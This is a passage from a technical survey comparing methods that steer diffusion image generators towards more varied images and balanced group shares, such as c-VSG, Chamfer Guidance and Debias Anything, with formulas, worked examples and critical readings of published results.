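The second run pulls the features back towards values that the network can turn into a normal picture. Bhat and colleagues compared several methods on FLUX.1-dev, generating eight images for each of 553 prompts, mostly about objects. A higher DreamSim score means more variety.

| Method | Vendi Score (maximum 8) | DreamSim | CLIPScore | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.77 | 0.27 | 32.43 | 1.59 |
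| Particle guidance | 3.16 | 0.31 | 32.22 | 2.94 |
| CADS | 7.31 | 0.69 | 18.05 | 1.59 |
| Feature self-guidance | 3.57 | 0.40 | 32.05 | 1.70 |

CADS looked best on diversity only because its images no longer followed the prompt. The settings may have caused this, since CADS kept its CLIP score in the original Stable Diffusion test. Bhat and colleagues' feature self-guidance added about 0.8 effective images out of eight with very little overhead. They did not count groups, and they warn that the method may inherit the pretrained model's biases.

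### SelfDebias: balancing clusters nobody has named

SelfDebias, the method by Korada and colleagues, adds a target to the search for variety. It finds clusters of similar images and tries to fill them evenly:

1. Generate 2,000 images for a prompt and record the activations in the middle of the denoising network.
2. Train a small add-on network, the projector, to predict the finished image's CLIP features from these activations.
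3. Sort the predicted features into clusters. A silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, guides the choice of their number. The program can then split each cluster further.
4. While generating a new batch, estimate how strongly each unfinished image belongs to each cluster, and average this over the batch to get the cluster shares P.
5. Adjust the activations h to bring P closer to the target shares U.

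Step 5 lowers L, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from U:

h ← h − γ · ∇L

γ sets the size of the adjustment. A cluster that the program has split off d times gets a weight of 1/(d + 1), and dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives U. If one cluster stays whole and another splits in two, the weights are 1, ½ and ½, so the targets are 50%, 25% and 25%.

The method leaves the generator's weights fixed and requires no image labeling, but it does require a training run. It also works only with diffusion models built on a U-Net, the kind of network in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it can't be used with newer models such as FLUX.

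Korada and colleagues did measure group shares. The table gives the fairness discrepancy (FD) for faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with equal shares as the target.

| Measure | Unmodified | Two clusters | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD, gender | 0.317 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| FD, race | 0.387 | not reported | 0.237 |
| FD, age | 0.488 | not reported | 0.272 |
| FD, all three combined | 0.385 | not reported | 0.297 |
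| FID | 72.37 | 70.52 | 87.08 |

The two clusters happened to match gender, and the split went from about 72/28 to almost exactly even. Five methods set to balance gender had FDs between 0.019 and 0.227, with Fair Diffusion the worst. Even a perfectly balanced generator would average an FD of about 0.018 on samples of 1,000 images, so the ranking of the best methods means little unless the samples were very large. The improvement over the unmodified generator is far too large to be chance.

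Clusters found with the general prompt "a photo of a person" also reduced imbalance in images of occupations. The imbalance ratio, where zero is best, fell from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians and from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors.

Race and age improved much less, and they needed many clusters, which made FID clearly worse. An earlier method, which uses attribute labels and corrects one attribute at a time, reached 0.188 for race and 0.194 for age and worsened FID less.

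This is because the clusters are not categories of a single attribute, so filling them evenly does not make the races, ages or genders equal. Of the five clusters that Korada and colleagues illustrate, one contains mainly men, one contains people with darker skin and one contains people with Asian features. The other two are mixed, with faces that look Indian or white. The targets also depend on how the program splits the data. If the men end up in two clusters and the women in three, all at the same depth, each cluster gets a target of 20% and the overall target is 60% women.

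With other prompts, the target can be arbitrary. For "a peaceful moment", the method reduced the number of scenes without people from 20 out of 32 to 16, which Korada and colleagues count as less bias. But a change of four pictures could easily be chance, and nobody had decided that half the scenes should include people. Korada and colleagues acknowledge that clusters may not match concepts people recognise, and that the method can only balance what the model already generates. d'Audiffret and colleagues add that users can set targets only for the clusters the program finds, so they cannot ask for a particular share of elderly people if no cluster corresponds to age.

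### Does variety correct group shares?

None of these experiments shows that greater variety alone corrects group shares. SelfDebias comes closest, but its success with gender came from pushing two clusters towards equal size, and those clusters happened to be men and women. Diverse Diffusion offers some evidence that rare groups turn up in more batches. That may be enough for someone who needs only one suitable picture from a set, but it does not help much if the aim is for half of all pictured firefighters to be women.

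d'Audiffret and colleagues likewise conclude that promoting diversity does not ensure fair representation, and they combine it with a named attribute. The question would be cheap to test for particle guidance, CADS or SPARKE. A researcher could generate a few thousand portraits per occupation at several strengths and count the groups with a classifier that played no part in the steering. Until someone does, a higher diversity score is no reason to expect a fairer split.

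## Diversity guidance tied to real photographs: objects by region

An image generator asked for a car in Africa will probably produce a boxy vehicle on a dirt road, then a similar one on the next try. Guiding it to make the images differ more from each other can also produce cars with impossible shapes or pictures with no car at all. A few methods therefore also use real photographs as guidance, which keeps the variation close to how such objects look.

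*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) measured regional skew by comparing images of dozens of everyday objects from five generators with real photographs. The prompts named an object alone ("car"), an object and a region ("car in Africa"), or an object and a country. When the prompt named only the object, the images matched real photographs from each region about equally well. When it also named a region, images for Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to score lower on both realism and diversity than those for Europe and the Americas. The generated cars in Africa were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert scenes, which were rare in the real photographs. The generated stoves in West Asia were bowls of burning coal or stood outdoors.

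In four of the five generators, adding the region lowered both scores overall, so naming the region seems to introduce the stereotype. Country names did better. The cars for Africa then included sedans as well as SUVs, and more of the scenes had some infrastructure, though rural settings still dominated. Naming a country only requires a change to the prompt, so it is worth trying before any change to the sampling steps.

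More recent generators have the same problem. Basu and colleagues collected wealth ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Images for India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while those for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK averaged 3.53. FLUX.1-dev was a partial exception because it drew nearly everything in excellent condition, with an average of 4.73 out of 5 for upkeep. This removes the run-down cars, but the images still show too little variation in condition.

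### Two collections of reference photographs

Hall and colleagues compared the generated images with two collections of photographs, GeoDE and DollarStreet. For GeoDE, residents of six world regions photographed common objects. Each object had to fill at least a quarter of the picture, with nothing blocking it and no blur. Hall and colleagues used 27 kinds of object from GeoDE, with 180 photographs of each per region. For DollarStreet, professional and volunteer photographers recorded household objects and scenes around the world, with a focus on poor and remote places. DollarStreet has no minimum object size, and the number of pictures differs a lot between regions.

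The choice of photo collection can reverse the result. Adding "in Africa" to the prompts made the images worse when judged against GeoDE but better when judged against DollarStreet. Hall and colleagues suggest that this is because DollarStreet's poorer homes and prominent backgrounds look more like the generators' stereotypes. Neither collection is a random sample of a region's objects, so neither can establish what share of African cars should look run-down.

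GeoDE shows that real objects vary more than generated ones. On the diversity scale of Basu and colleagues, its photographs scored 0.60 for the appearance of objects, compared with 0.44 for generated images, and 0.61 for their upkeep, compared with 0.34.

### How contextualized Vendi Score Guidance works

Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, present a method called c-VSG for short. It uses the Vendi Score, the effective number of different images in a set, in two opposite ways. The program keeps a memory of the images it has already made for a prompt, and a small set of real photographs of the object. It then works as follows:

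1. Put one generated image in the memory.
2. Start the next image from random noise and denoise it in the usual way.
3. At every fifth step, estimate the finished picture and compute its CLIP features. Use them to work out two Vendi Scores, one for the picture together with the memory and one for the picture together with the photographs.
4. Push the picture in the direction that raises the first score and lowers the second.
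5. Add the finished picture to the memory and go back to step 2.

The push changes the score, the direction that makes the half-formed picture xₜ more probable:

direction = ∇ log p(xₜ | y) + α · ∇VS(x̂₀, M) − β · ∇VS(x̂₀, R)

The first term is the ordinary direction for prompt y. M is the memory, R is the set of photographs, and x̂₀ is the estimate of the finished picture. Each ∇VS is the direction that raises its Vendi Score fastest. Adding the α term therefore moves the picture away from earlier images, and subtracting the β term moves it closer to the photographs. By default α is 1 and β is 2.

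Suppose the memory and the photograph set each contain one picture. A half-formed car has a similarity of 0.9 to the remembered car and 0.5 to the photographed one. The Vendi Scores are then 1.22 for the memory and 1.75 for the photograph set. The push is meant to raise the 1.22, which makes the car look less like the remembered one, and to lower the 1.75, which makes it look more like the photographed one.

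Askari Hemmat and colleagues write the formula as if the network's noise prediction were the score. The two point in opposite directions, so a program that adds the push to the noise prediction has to reverse both signs.

### The test on GeoDE

Askari Hemmat and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "car in Africa", using two photographs per object. They compared it with several alternatives, including these:

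- Synonyms: replace "car" with words such as "automobile" or "motorcar" in some of the prompts.
- Paraphrasing: have a language model, Llama 2, rewrite the prompt to fit the collection's rules, for example by asking for a well-lit object that fills a quarter of the frame.
- Semantic Guidance: use the technique behind Fair Diffusion to push the image away from the name of the region.
- Textual Inversion: learn a new text embedding for each object from four photographs.

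They measured realism by precision and diversity by recall, and combined the two in an F1 score, which is low if either is low. They computed these scores separately for each region, then reported the average across regions and the scores for the region with the lowest F1. They chose each method's settings from the results for the other regions, so that no method was tuned on the region being scored. CLIPScore, on a scale up to 1, covers only the worst-matching tenth of each object's images, which are the most likely to lack the object.

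| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, worst region | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.242 |
| Synonyms | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.357 | 0.306 | 0.215 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.338 | 0.449 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.231 |
| Semantic Guidance | 0.459 | 0.391 | 0.420 | 0.401 | 0.245 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.409 | 0.338 | 0.369 | 0.363 | 0.234 |
| Diversity push alone | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.399 | 0.356 | 0.180 |
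| Photographs alone | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.261 |
| c-VSG (both) | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.455 | 0.444 | 0.254 |

Diversity guidance alone raised recall from 0.337 to 0.470, but precision fell from 0.413 to 0.349 and CLIPScore from 0.242 to 0.180. Some objects had unrealistic shapes and colours, and some pictures turned black-and-white. Adding the photographs raised recall to 0.493 and brought both precision and CLIPScore slightly above the unmodified generator's scores.

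Semantic Guidance came closest among the alternatives, even though it weakens part of the user's request. It helps because the generator exaggerates regional features, so weakening "Africa" moves the image closer to an ordinary car. But someone has to know about the exaggeration beforehand.

### The photographs do most of the work

On GeoDE, the photographs alone raised F1 from 0.364 to 0.446, which is 90% of the full method's gain. The proportion was the same on DollarStreet, where the photographs raised F1 from 0.448 to 0.492 and the full method reached 0.497. Adding the memory on GeoDE improved recall by 0.029 but slightly lowered precision and CLIPScore. It raised F1 by 0.009, which is weak evidence that the memory helps at all, because Askari Hemmat and colleagues give no margins of error and F1 varied by about as much when they changed the number of photographs per object (0.455 for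 two, 0.448 for four, 0.455 for eight and 0.460 for twenty).

The photographs' contribution is less clear. The program drew them at random from all regions, so a photograph of a European car could guide images of "car in Africa". When Askari Hemmat and colleagues used four photographs from the right region instead of four from anywhere, average F1 rose only from 0.448 to 0.454. The worst region's recall improved more, from 0.438 to 0.459. If the photographs helped mainly by supplying information about what African cars look like, their origin should have mattered more.

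Much of the gain may come from photographic style. The example photographs were not in the test set, but they came from the same collection and were taken under the same rules. With c-VSG, dogs became larger and more central, as GeoDE's rules require. With more weight on the example photographs, cars more often faced the camera, as they do in the reference photographs. Both changes bring the images closer to GeoDE and so can raise precision and recall without making the cars any more typical of Africa.

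The Vendi Score is also a poor measure of the problem that motivated the method. Basu and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.56 with variety in the appearance of objects, but at only 0.06 with variety in their upkeep. There is therefore little reason to expect that guidance that raises the score will produce well-kept cars among run-down ones. Askari Hemmat and colleagues noticed less dilapidated cars and cooking pots for Africa, but they judged this by eye. Counting the worn cars and dirt roads before and after guidance would be a much better test.

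### Who chooses the photographs

Each object has only two photographs, so whoever picks them strongly influences the output. Two photographs of new cars on paved streets and two of old cars on dirt roads would steer images for the prompt "car in Nigeria" in opposite directions, and both pairs could be real photographs from Nigeria. The formula has no target distribution, so a user can't ask for paved roads in 60% of the images.

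Using more photographs doesn't solve this, perhaps because guiding images towards a lower Vendi Score favours a blend of the photographs over a close match to any one of them. Suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.5. Adding a generated image that exactly matches one of them gives the three pictures a Vendi Score of 1.67, while adding one with features halfway between the two gives 1.57. More photographs would then define a better average without making the generator cover the whole range.

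### Order, memory and computing time

Each image depends on all the earlier ones for the same prompt. Reproducing the fiftieth image requires the features of the previous 49 as well as its own starting noise, and a different order would give different images. The program also can't make the images in parallel without changing the method, which slows down a service that returns four at once, since the second image has to wait for the first.

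The time needed to compute the Vendi Score grows roughly with the cube of the number of images, so doubling the number of images makes the computation take about eight times as long. Jalali and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred images. They also note that c-VSG needs the same prompt throughout. In their comparison, steering by compressed images used about 20 GB of graphics memory, compared with 35 GB for steering by CLIP features, and produced fewer visual flaws.

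Generating an image with c-VSG took 6.69 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 2.49 seconds without it. Applying the guidance every 25 steps instead of every five reduced the time to 2.95 seconds. Recall stayed high at 0.498, but precision fell to 0.364, below the unmodified generator's, and F1 was 0.420. Semantic Guidance reached the same F1 in 3.20 seconds and needs no photographs. Textual Inversion took the longest to prepare, at half an hour per object, or 13.5 hours for all 27.

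### What people thought

Askari Hemmat and colleagues ran a preliminary study with participants in five countries, who gave 900 judgements on 1,200 generated and 600 real images. The participants picked c-VSG's images as closer in diversity to the real photographs 1.44 times as often as they picked the unmodified generator's, or about 59% to 41% excluding ties. c-VSG's best result was 72.6% for a single object and 61.4% for a single region.

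This is modest support for the method. Askari Hemmat and colleagues warn that a different layout of the task could change the result, and five countries can't represent six world regions. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), a study of how people judge such images, recommends using several annotators per region, because people from the same region may disagree. A larger study of c-VSG with several annotators per region would be more informative than another automated score.

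### A stricter measure of diversity

*Increasing the Utility of Synthetic Images through Chamfer Guidance* (Dall'Asen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GeoDE test with a different measure of diversity, and its results are less favourable to c-VSG. Several of the researchers also developed c-VSG, so this was not an independent test.

A few strange images can inflate recall, the share of real photographs that fall inside balls drawn around the generated images. Each ball extends to the image's nearest generated neighbours, so an image far from the others gets a large ball. Suppose each image has only one feature, ten photographs have the values 0 to 9, and each ball reaches only the nearest neighbour. Generated images at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 cover one photograph, so recall is 10%. A strange image at 20 adds a ball with a radius of 15.9, which contains five more photographs and raises recall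 to 60%.

Coverage avoids this by drawing the balls around the photographs and measuring the share of balls that contain a generated image. In the example, coverage is 30% with or without the bizarre image. Hall and colleagues had already used coverage for this reason. The problem matters for c-VSG, which rewards unusual images and so is likely to produce some bizarre ones.

The table shows averages across the regions, and F1 now combines precision and coverage. Dall'Asen and colleagues retuned each method's settings for this new F1.

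| Method | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.459 | 0.374 | 0.412 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.338 | 0.320 | 0.329 |
| Semantic Guidance | 0.458 | 0.375 | 0.412 |
| Diversity push alone | 0.349 | 0.357 | 0.353 |
| c-VSG, two photographs | 0.424 | 0.446 | 0.435 |
| c-VSG, four photographs | 0.428 | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| Chamfer Guidance, two photographs | 0.539 | 0.446 | 0.488 |
| Chamfer Guidance, four photographs | 0.549 | 0.459 | 0.500 |

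The diversity push alone now does worse than the unmodified generator, even on diversity. Semantic Guidance no longer has an advantage, and c-VSG keeps a small one with two photographs but none with four. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, c-VSG had the highest recall (0.738) of all the methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its coverage (0.568) was slightly below the unmodified generator's (0.580) at the same guidance scale. Much of the diversity that Askari Hemmat and colleagues measured may therefore have come from outliers.

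### Chamfer Guidance

Chamfer Guidance, the new method in the table, replaces both Vendi Scores with one distance between a batch of generated images Y and a set of photographs X:

L = average over x in X of min ‖x − y‖² + average over y in Y of min ‖x − y‖²

Each minimum is the squared distance to the nearest member of the other set. The first average is small when every photograph has a generated image close to it, which requires variety. The second is small when every generated image is close to some photograph, which requires realism. Every fifth step, the program moves the batch in the direction that lowers L.

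Suppose two photographs have the values 0 and 10, and the batch contains two images. If both images have the value 5, each average is 25 and L is 50. If both copy the first photograph, the averages are 50 and 0, so L is still 50. L approaches zero only when there is an image close to each photograph. Chamfer Guidance therefore favors batches that cover all the photographs, while c-VSG tends to blend them.

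With two photographs, Chamfer Guidance and c-VSG had the same coverage, and Chamfer Guidance led only in precision. With four, it led in both. The feature network doesn't explain the difference. Chamfer Guidance normally measures distance with DINOv2, but it still reached an F1 of 0.495 with CLIP, the network c-VSG uses. The scoring used features from a third network, Inception. Under the older F1, which uses recall, the methods were almost tied at 0.460 and 0.455, so the case for Chamfer Guidance depends on accepting coverage as a better measure than recall, and the outlier problem is a good reason to accept it.

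The method needs no memory of earlier images, so the order of generation matters only within a batch. It also works without classifier-free guidance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and Dall’Asen and colleagues estimate that omitting the guidance saves 31% of the computation. Their estimate seems to leave out the backward pass that computes the push, so the real saving is probably smaller.

The more closely the generated images match the photographs, the more the choice of photographs matters. If all four show cars on dirt roads, even the best possible batch will too. The method also needs photographs of each object, so it suits a fixed list of objects better than a service where people can type anything. Dall'Asen and colleagues suggest searching a large captioned collection for photographs that fit each prompt. If that collection came from the web, a search for "car in Africa" could return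 the same photographs of dusty cars that the generator learned from.

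## Setting group shares while keeping diversity: Debias Anything

Reference photographs can keep generated images varied, but users cannot use them to specify that half of the images should show women. Some methods accept such a target and steer a whole batch of images towards it. This steering tends to make the images more alike, so Debias Anything, one of the newest of these methods, also steers towards unusual images.

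### Balancing Act: a target for the whole batch

*Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) first describes an attempt to assign each image a gender in advance and push it towards that gender. The generator was a diffusion model that produces celebrity faces, most of them women. The researchers sorted the women into four groups by how close a classifier placed them to the boundary between female and male. Faces near the boundary turned into natural-looking men, but faces far from it came out distorted, so assigning genders at random distorts many images.

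Their own method sets a target only for the batch, so the easier images can change and the others can stay as they are:

1. Take 2,000 photographs, half with the attribute and half without. Work out the activations each would produce in the middle of the denoising network, and fit a simple linear classifier to them for every denoising step. This takes about eight minutes per attribute.
2. Generate a batch of images together, normally 100. At each step the classifier gives every unfinished image a probability of showing, say, a man. The average of these probabilities is the estimated group share P.
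3. Measure the distance between P and the target, and adjust the activations to reduce it, as SelfDebias does with its clusters.

For an image with probability p, the push in step 3 is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an ambiguous face (p = 0.5) and 0.02 for one that is almost certainly a woman's (p = 0.02), so the ambiguous face gets about 13 times the push. But the program can also reach the target without balancing anything, because four ambiguous faces with a probability of 0.5 each average out to an even split.

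In tests with 10,000 images, the fairness discrepancy (FD), the distance from the target shares, fell from 0.178 to 0.049 for gender and from 0.251 to 0.014 for eyeglasses. Assigning each image a gender in advance left an FD of 0.113. The FD for gender fell from 0.108 with two images per batch to 0.046 with 100, and larger batches did not improve it further. Uneven targets were harder to reach, and with a target of 80% men, the output was about 12 percentage points off.

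D'Audiffret and colleagues did not reproduce the eyeglasses result when they reran the method on the same generator. They measured an FD of 0.666 before steering and 0.187 after. Their figure before steering implies that about 3% of the unguided faces wore eyeglasses, while Parihar and colleagues' figure implies about 32%. The lower share is more believable because only about 5% of the training photographs show eyeglasses. Parihar and colleagues averaged the classifier's confidence, while d'Audiffret and colleagues counted labels and corrected the count with CLEAM, which may explain much of the difference.

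### Why steering makes images more alike

In theory, guidance of strength w makes an image x more likely by a factor of e^(w · f(x)), where f(x) is the score for the wanted attribute. Suppose the aim is to generate more women, and two women's faces score 0.3 and 0.1. With w = 5, guidance favours the first face by a factor of e^(5 · 0.2) ≈ 2.7, and with w = 20, by a factor of about 55. Strong guidance will therefore make short-haired women in profile rare if they score lower than long-haired women facing the camera, even though both count equally towards the target.

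Real samplers follow this formula only loosely, but they show the same tendency. *What does guidance do?* (2024) found through theoretical analysis that the entropy of the generated samples tends towards zero as guidance gets stronger. Image quality can suffer too. When Parihar and colleagues increased the guidance strength, FD improved but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) got worse.

In *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh (2026) measured how much Balancing Act reduces variety. They grouped 1,000 faces by which of eight example photographs each most resembled, then averaged the LPIPS distance within the groups. The drop in this average was fairly small, from 0.61 without steering to 0.57 with Balancing Act.

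### Score Guidance: assigning each image once

Tiwary and colleagues' method needs no trained classifier. Partway through denoising, it compares every unfinished image with a description such as "a male person". It assigns the best-matching half to the male group and the rest to the female group, then pushes each image towards its group.

A second version replaces the descriptions with eight example photographs per group. The program averages them into an anchor e and pulls the estimate of each finished picture, x̂₀, to within a distance r of its group's anchor:

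x̂₀ ← x̂₀ − (x̂₀ − e) · (1 − r / ‖x̂₀ − e‖)

If a picture is 10 units from the anchor and r is 4, the bracket on the right is 0.6, so the picture moves 6 units closer. In practice the program makes this change through the network's activations.

Pulling every image in a group towards the same average could easily reduce variety. With one example photograph per group, the average LPIPS score, which is higher when images are more varied, fell from the unguided generator's 0.61 to 0.15. With eight, it was 0.64. Tiwary and colleagues suggest that the guidance leads the generator to make kinds of images it rarely produces on its own.

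The evidence on image quality conflicts. Tiwary and colleagues report an FID of 34.6 for gender, compared with 50.3 for Balancing Act. In the rerun by d'Audiffret and colleagues, Score Guidance scored 64.7 and Balancing Act 50.1. D'Audiffret and colleagues suspect that the original test used different reference photographs. Tiwary and colleagues probably copied their Balancing Act scores, which are identical to those published in 2024, so different photographs would make their comparison meaningless.

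### How Debias Anything reads an unfinished image

Debias Anything, the method by d'Audiffret and colleagues, also takes its groups from short descriptions. To compare an unfinished image with a description, the program needs some idea of what the finished image will show. The text version of Score Guidance estimates the finished image and gives the estimate to CLIP. But early in denoising, when the generator sets coarse features such as gender, the estimate is a blurred average of many possible images.

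Debias Anything instead uses a small add-on network, the adapter. Its training works like this:

1. Take a clean image x₀ and compute its embedding E(x₀) with SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP.
2. Add a random amount of noise and run the noisy image through the generator, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Give the generator's internal activations h to the adapter φ, which predicts the clean image's embedding.
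4. Adjust the adapter to lower the loss 1 − φ(h) · E(x₀), which is zero when the prediction points in exactly the right direction.

This requires no attribute labels, and one adapter serves every attribute. SelfDebias, by contrast, trains a network for each prompt.

The adapter still has to be trained. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating 50,000 training images took 6.2 hours on one graphics processor, and training took another 11. The prompts for those images covered "a person" and the same four occupations that d'Audiffret and colleagues later tested, so it is unknown how well the adapter works for occupations it wasn't trained on.

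The adapter helps most with rare attributes. On a smaller model of celebrity faces, the strongest push towards eyeglasses lowered FD from 0.614 to 0.156 with the adapter, but only to 0.489 when the program applied the encoder to the blurred estimate. For gender, which was nearly balanced already, the two methods worked about equally well.

### From two sentences to a score

To steer gender, the program subtracts the embedding of "a photo of a man" from that of "a photo of a woman" and scales the result to length one. This gives a direction Δ. The score of an unfinished image is

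a = φ(h) · Δ

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (0.8, 0.6) for the woman's sentence and (0.8, −0.6) for the man's. The first number, which represents what the sentences share, cancels out, and Δ is (0, 1). An image with the predicted embedding (0.96, 0.28) then scores 0.28, so it is closer to "woman". For an attribute with three or more values, the program subtracts a neutral sentence, "a photo of a person", from each description.

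The exact wording seems to matter little. Five different pairs of sentences for gender, from "lady" and "gentleman" to "female person" and "male person", all changed the same two of six faces from women to men. Users can also describe attributes that have no labels. d'Audiffret and colleagues show examples of red hair and of dark-skinned women with sunglasses, but didn't count how often these succeeded.

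While an image is still mostly noise, its score is the average score of the pictures it could become. If half of those would score 0.2 and half −0.2, the average is zero. d'Audiffret and colleagues prove that guidance by this average approaches guidance by an ideal classifier as the uncertainty disappears. The guarantee is weak in practice because, at a guidance strength of 5, it allows the two to differ by up to about 275,000 times the variance of the score. The case for the method therefore depends on its measured results.

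### Assigning a batch of four

Suppose four images are being generated and the target is two women and two men. A positive score means "closer to woman". The program assigns two images to "woman" and two to "man" so that the sum of the "woman" images' scores minus the sum of the "man" images' scores is as high as possible.

| Image | Score | Assigned to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | woman | 0.05 |
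| B | −0.02 | woman | −0.02 |
| C | −0.10 | man | 0.10 |
| D | −0.30 | man | 0.30 |

The total is 0.43. Choosing A and C as the women would give 0.27, and choosing C and D would give −0.43. With two groups, the best assignment follows the ranking by score. Only B has to change, and it was the closest to "woman" of the three male-leaning images.

The program repeats the assignment at every guided step. If C's score rises to 0.01 while B's falls to −0.04, C replaces B as one of the two images assigned to "woman", and B goes back to "man". Score Guidance assigns each image only once, so it would keep pushing B towards "woman".

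A ranking is not enough when there are three or more groups. Suppose the target is one person from each age group, and three images have the scores below.

| Image | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Score Guidance fills one group after another. It would make A young and C middle-aged, leaving B to be old, for a total of 0.42. The best assignment makes B young, A middle-aged and C old, for a total of 0.77. Debias Anything finds this assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems.

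### The second push, towards rarer images

Once the assignment is settled, the program moves its estimate of each finished picture:

x̂₀ ← x̂₀ + σ² · ∇[w₁ · F + w₂ · R]

F is the total from the assignment, R measures how unusual the image is, and σ is the current noise level. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the strength of the two pushes.

To compute R, the program adds noise to the estimated picture and runs it through the generator again. A typical face comes back much the same, while an unusual one tends to drift towards something more typical. The adapter reads the activations before (h) and after (h′), and R is the disagreement between its two predictions:

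R = 1 − φ(h) · φ(h′)

An image whose predictions have a similarity of 0.95 has an R of 0.05, while one with a similarity of 0.8 has an R of 0.2 and counts as more unusual.

A malformed image may also change a lot when the generator denoises it again, so this push could favor flawed images. An older method that compares the images directly had this problem. At its strongest tested setting, precision fell from 0.97 to 0.77 and the images had visible flaws. The version that compares embeddings kept precision at 0.956 or higher at every strength tested. It added 3 to 12% to generation time in the largest runs.

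### Results on celebrity faces

d'Audiffret and colleagues ran all three methods on the generator from the Balancing Act tests, with even shares as the target. They generated 10,000 images per attribute and computed FID against photographs balanced on that attribute. They also ran their own method at two strengths, choosing the weaker one so that its FD came close to Balancing Act's.

| Method | Gender: FD | Gender: FID | Race: FD | Race: FID | Eyeglasses: FD | Eyeglasses: FID |
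|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.257 | 54.9 | 0.606 | 62.8 | 0.666 | 73.9 |
| Score Guidance | 0.001 | 64.7 | 0.012 | 65.4 | 0.075 | 66.8 |
| Balancing Act | 0.043 | 50.1 | 0.182 | 52.0 | 0.187 | 50.5 |
| Debias Anything, weaker | 0.057 | 50.7 | 0.159 | 54.2 | 0.183 | 45.4 |
| + diversity push | 0.050 | 48.7 | 0.147 | 52.7 | 0.184 | 45.2 |
| Debias Anything, stronger | 0.008 | 50.7 | 0.008 | 58.2 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
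| + diversity push | 0.008 | 50.0 | 0.008 | 58.0 | 0.065 | 59.8 |

At a similar FD, Debias Anything without the diversity push had a clearly better FID than Balancing Act for eyeglasses and a slightly worse one for gender and race, which is a good result for a method that had no labels to learn from. The stronger setting came about as close to the targets as Score Guidance, with an FID 7 to 14 points lower. For gender, the FDs of 0.001 and 0.008 correspond to a difference of only half a percentage point in the share of women.

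The diversity push improved FID from 50.7 to 48.7 for gender and from 54.2 to 52.7 for race, but only from 45.4 to 45.2 for eyeglasses. At the stronger setting, it made little difference to any attribute. Each score comes from a single run, but over five runs on the smaller face model, FID had a standard deviation of at most 0.3. The two-point gain for gender is therefore probably real, but the change for eyeglasses could easily be chance.

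FID is only an indirect measure of variety. On the smaller model, the diversity push raised the Vendi Score, the effective number of different images, from 6.26 to 6.43 when steering gender and from 6.62 to 6.91 when steering eyeglasses. Recall did not improve in either case. d'Audiffret and colleagues compared these scores with those from the fairness push alone, not with those from the unguided generator, so it is unclear how much of the lost variety came back. For gender, two simpler diversity pushes raised the Vendi Score about as much. The new push's main advantage was better balance, with an FD of 0.006 compared with 0.021 and 0.023.

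### Results on Stable Diffusion

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, d'Audiffret and colleagues used a test from the DiffLens work. DiffLens is a method that edits the generator's internal features, and *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how it finds these features. It splits the generator's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then uses sample images to measure how strongly each feature influences an attribute, and selects the most influential ones. This search is needed only once per generator.

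The test uses the prompt "A face of a" followed by doctor, firefighter, nurse or receptionist, with 500 images of each. The table gives the FD from even shares, averaged over the four occupations. ICM is another method that uses labelled images to find where the generator sets an attribute.

| Method | What it needs for each attribute | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | nothing | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
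| Latent editing | training | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| Balancing Act | labelled images | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Learned directions | training | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning the generator | a classifier and training | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | labelled images | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| ICM | labelled images | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Debias Anything | short descriptions | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

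Debias Anything lowered all three FDs to about 0.20 and improved FID from 120.1 to between 110.6 and 114.7. On a simple average of the three FDs, ICM (0.162), DiffLens (0.165) and learned directions (0.177) all did better than Debias Anything (0.200). d'Audiffret and colleagues stress that no other method got below 0.21 on all three attributes, but that threshold suits their own results. The main advantage of Debias Anything is that a user can name a new attribute without collecting labels or training anything further.

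Debias Anything takes the scores for other methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. Its own measurements of the unmodified generator are within about 0.005 of the published ones, so the comparison is probably sound.

### Male nurses remain hard to reach

The average FD for gender was 0.200, but results varied widely between occupations. Doctors were within two percentage points of an even split and firefighters within eight, but nurses were still 71% women and receptionists 77%. These shares are averages of the classifier's confidence, so some of the apparent progress may come from ambiguous faces.

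Guidance can make rare images more common, but Stable Diffusion generates almost no male nurses from a neutral prompt. The adapter was trained on the generator's own pictures, so hardly any of its training images showed male nurses. The same problem may explain why Balancing Act did worse here, with an average FD of 0.222 when nurses and receptionists were included, than in its original tests, where it reached 0.015 for doctors and 0.093 for firefighters.

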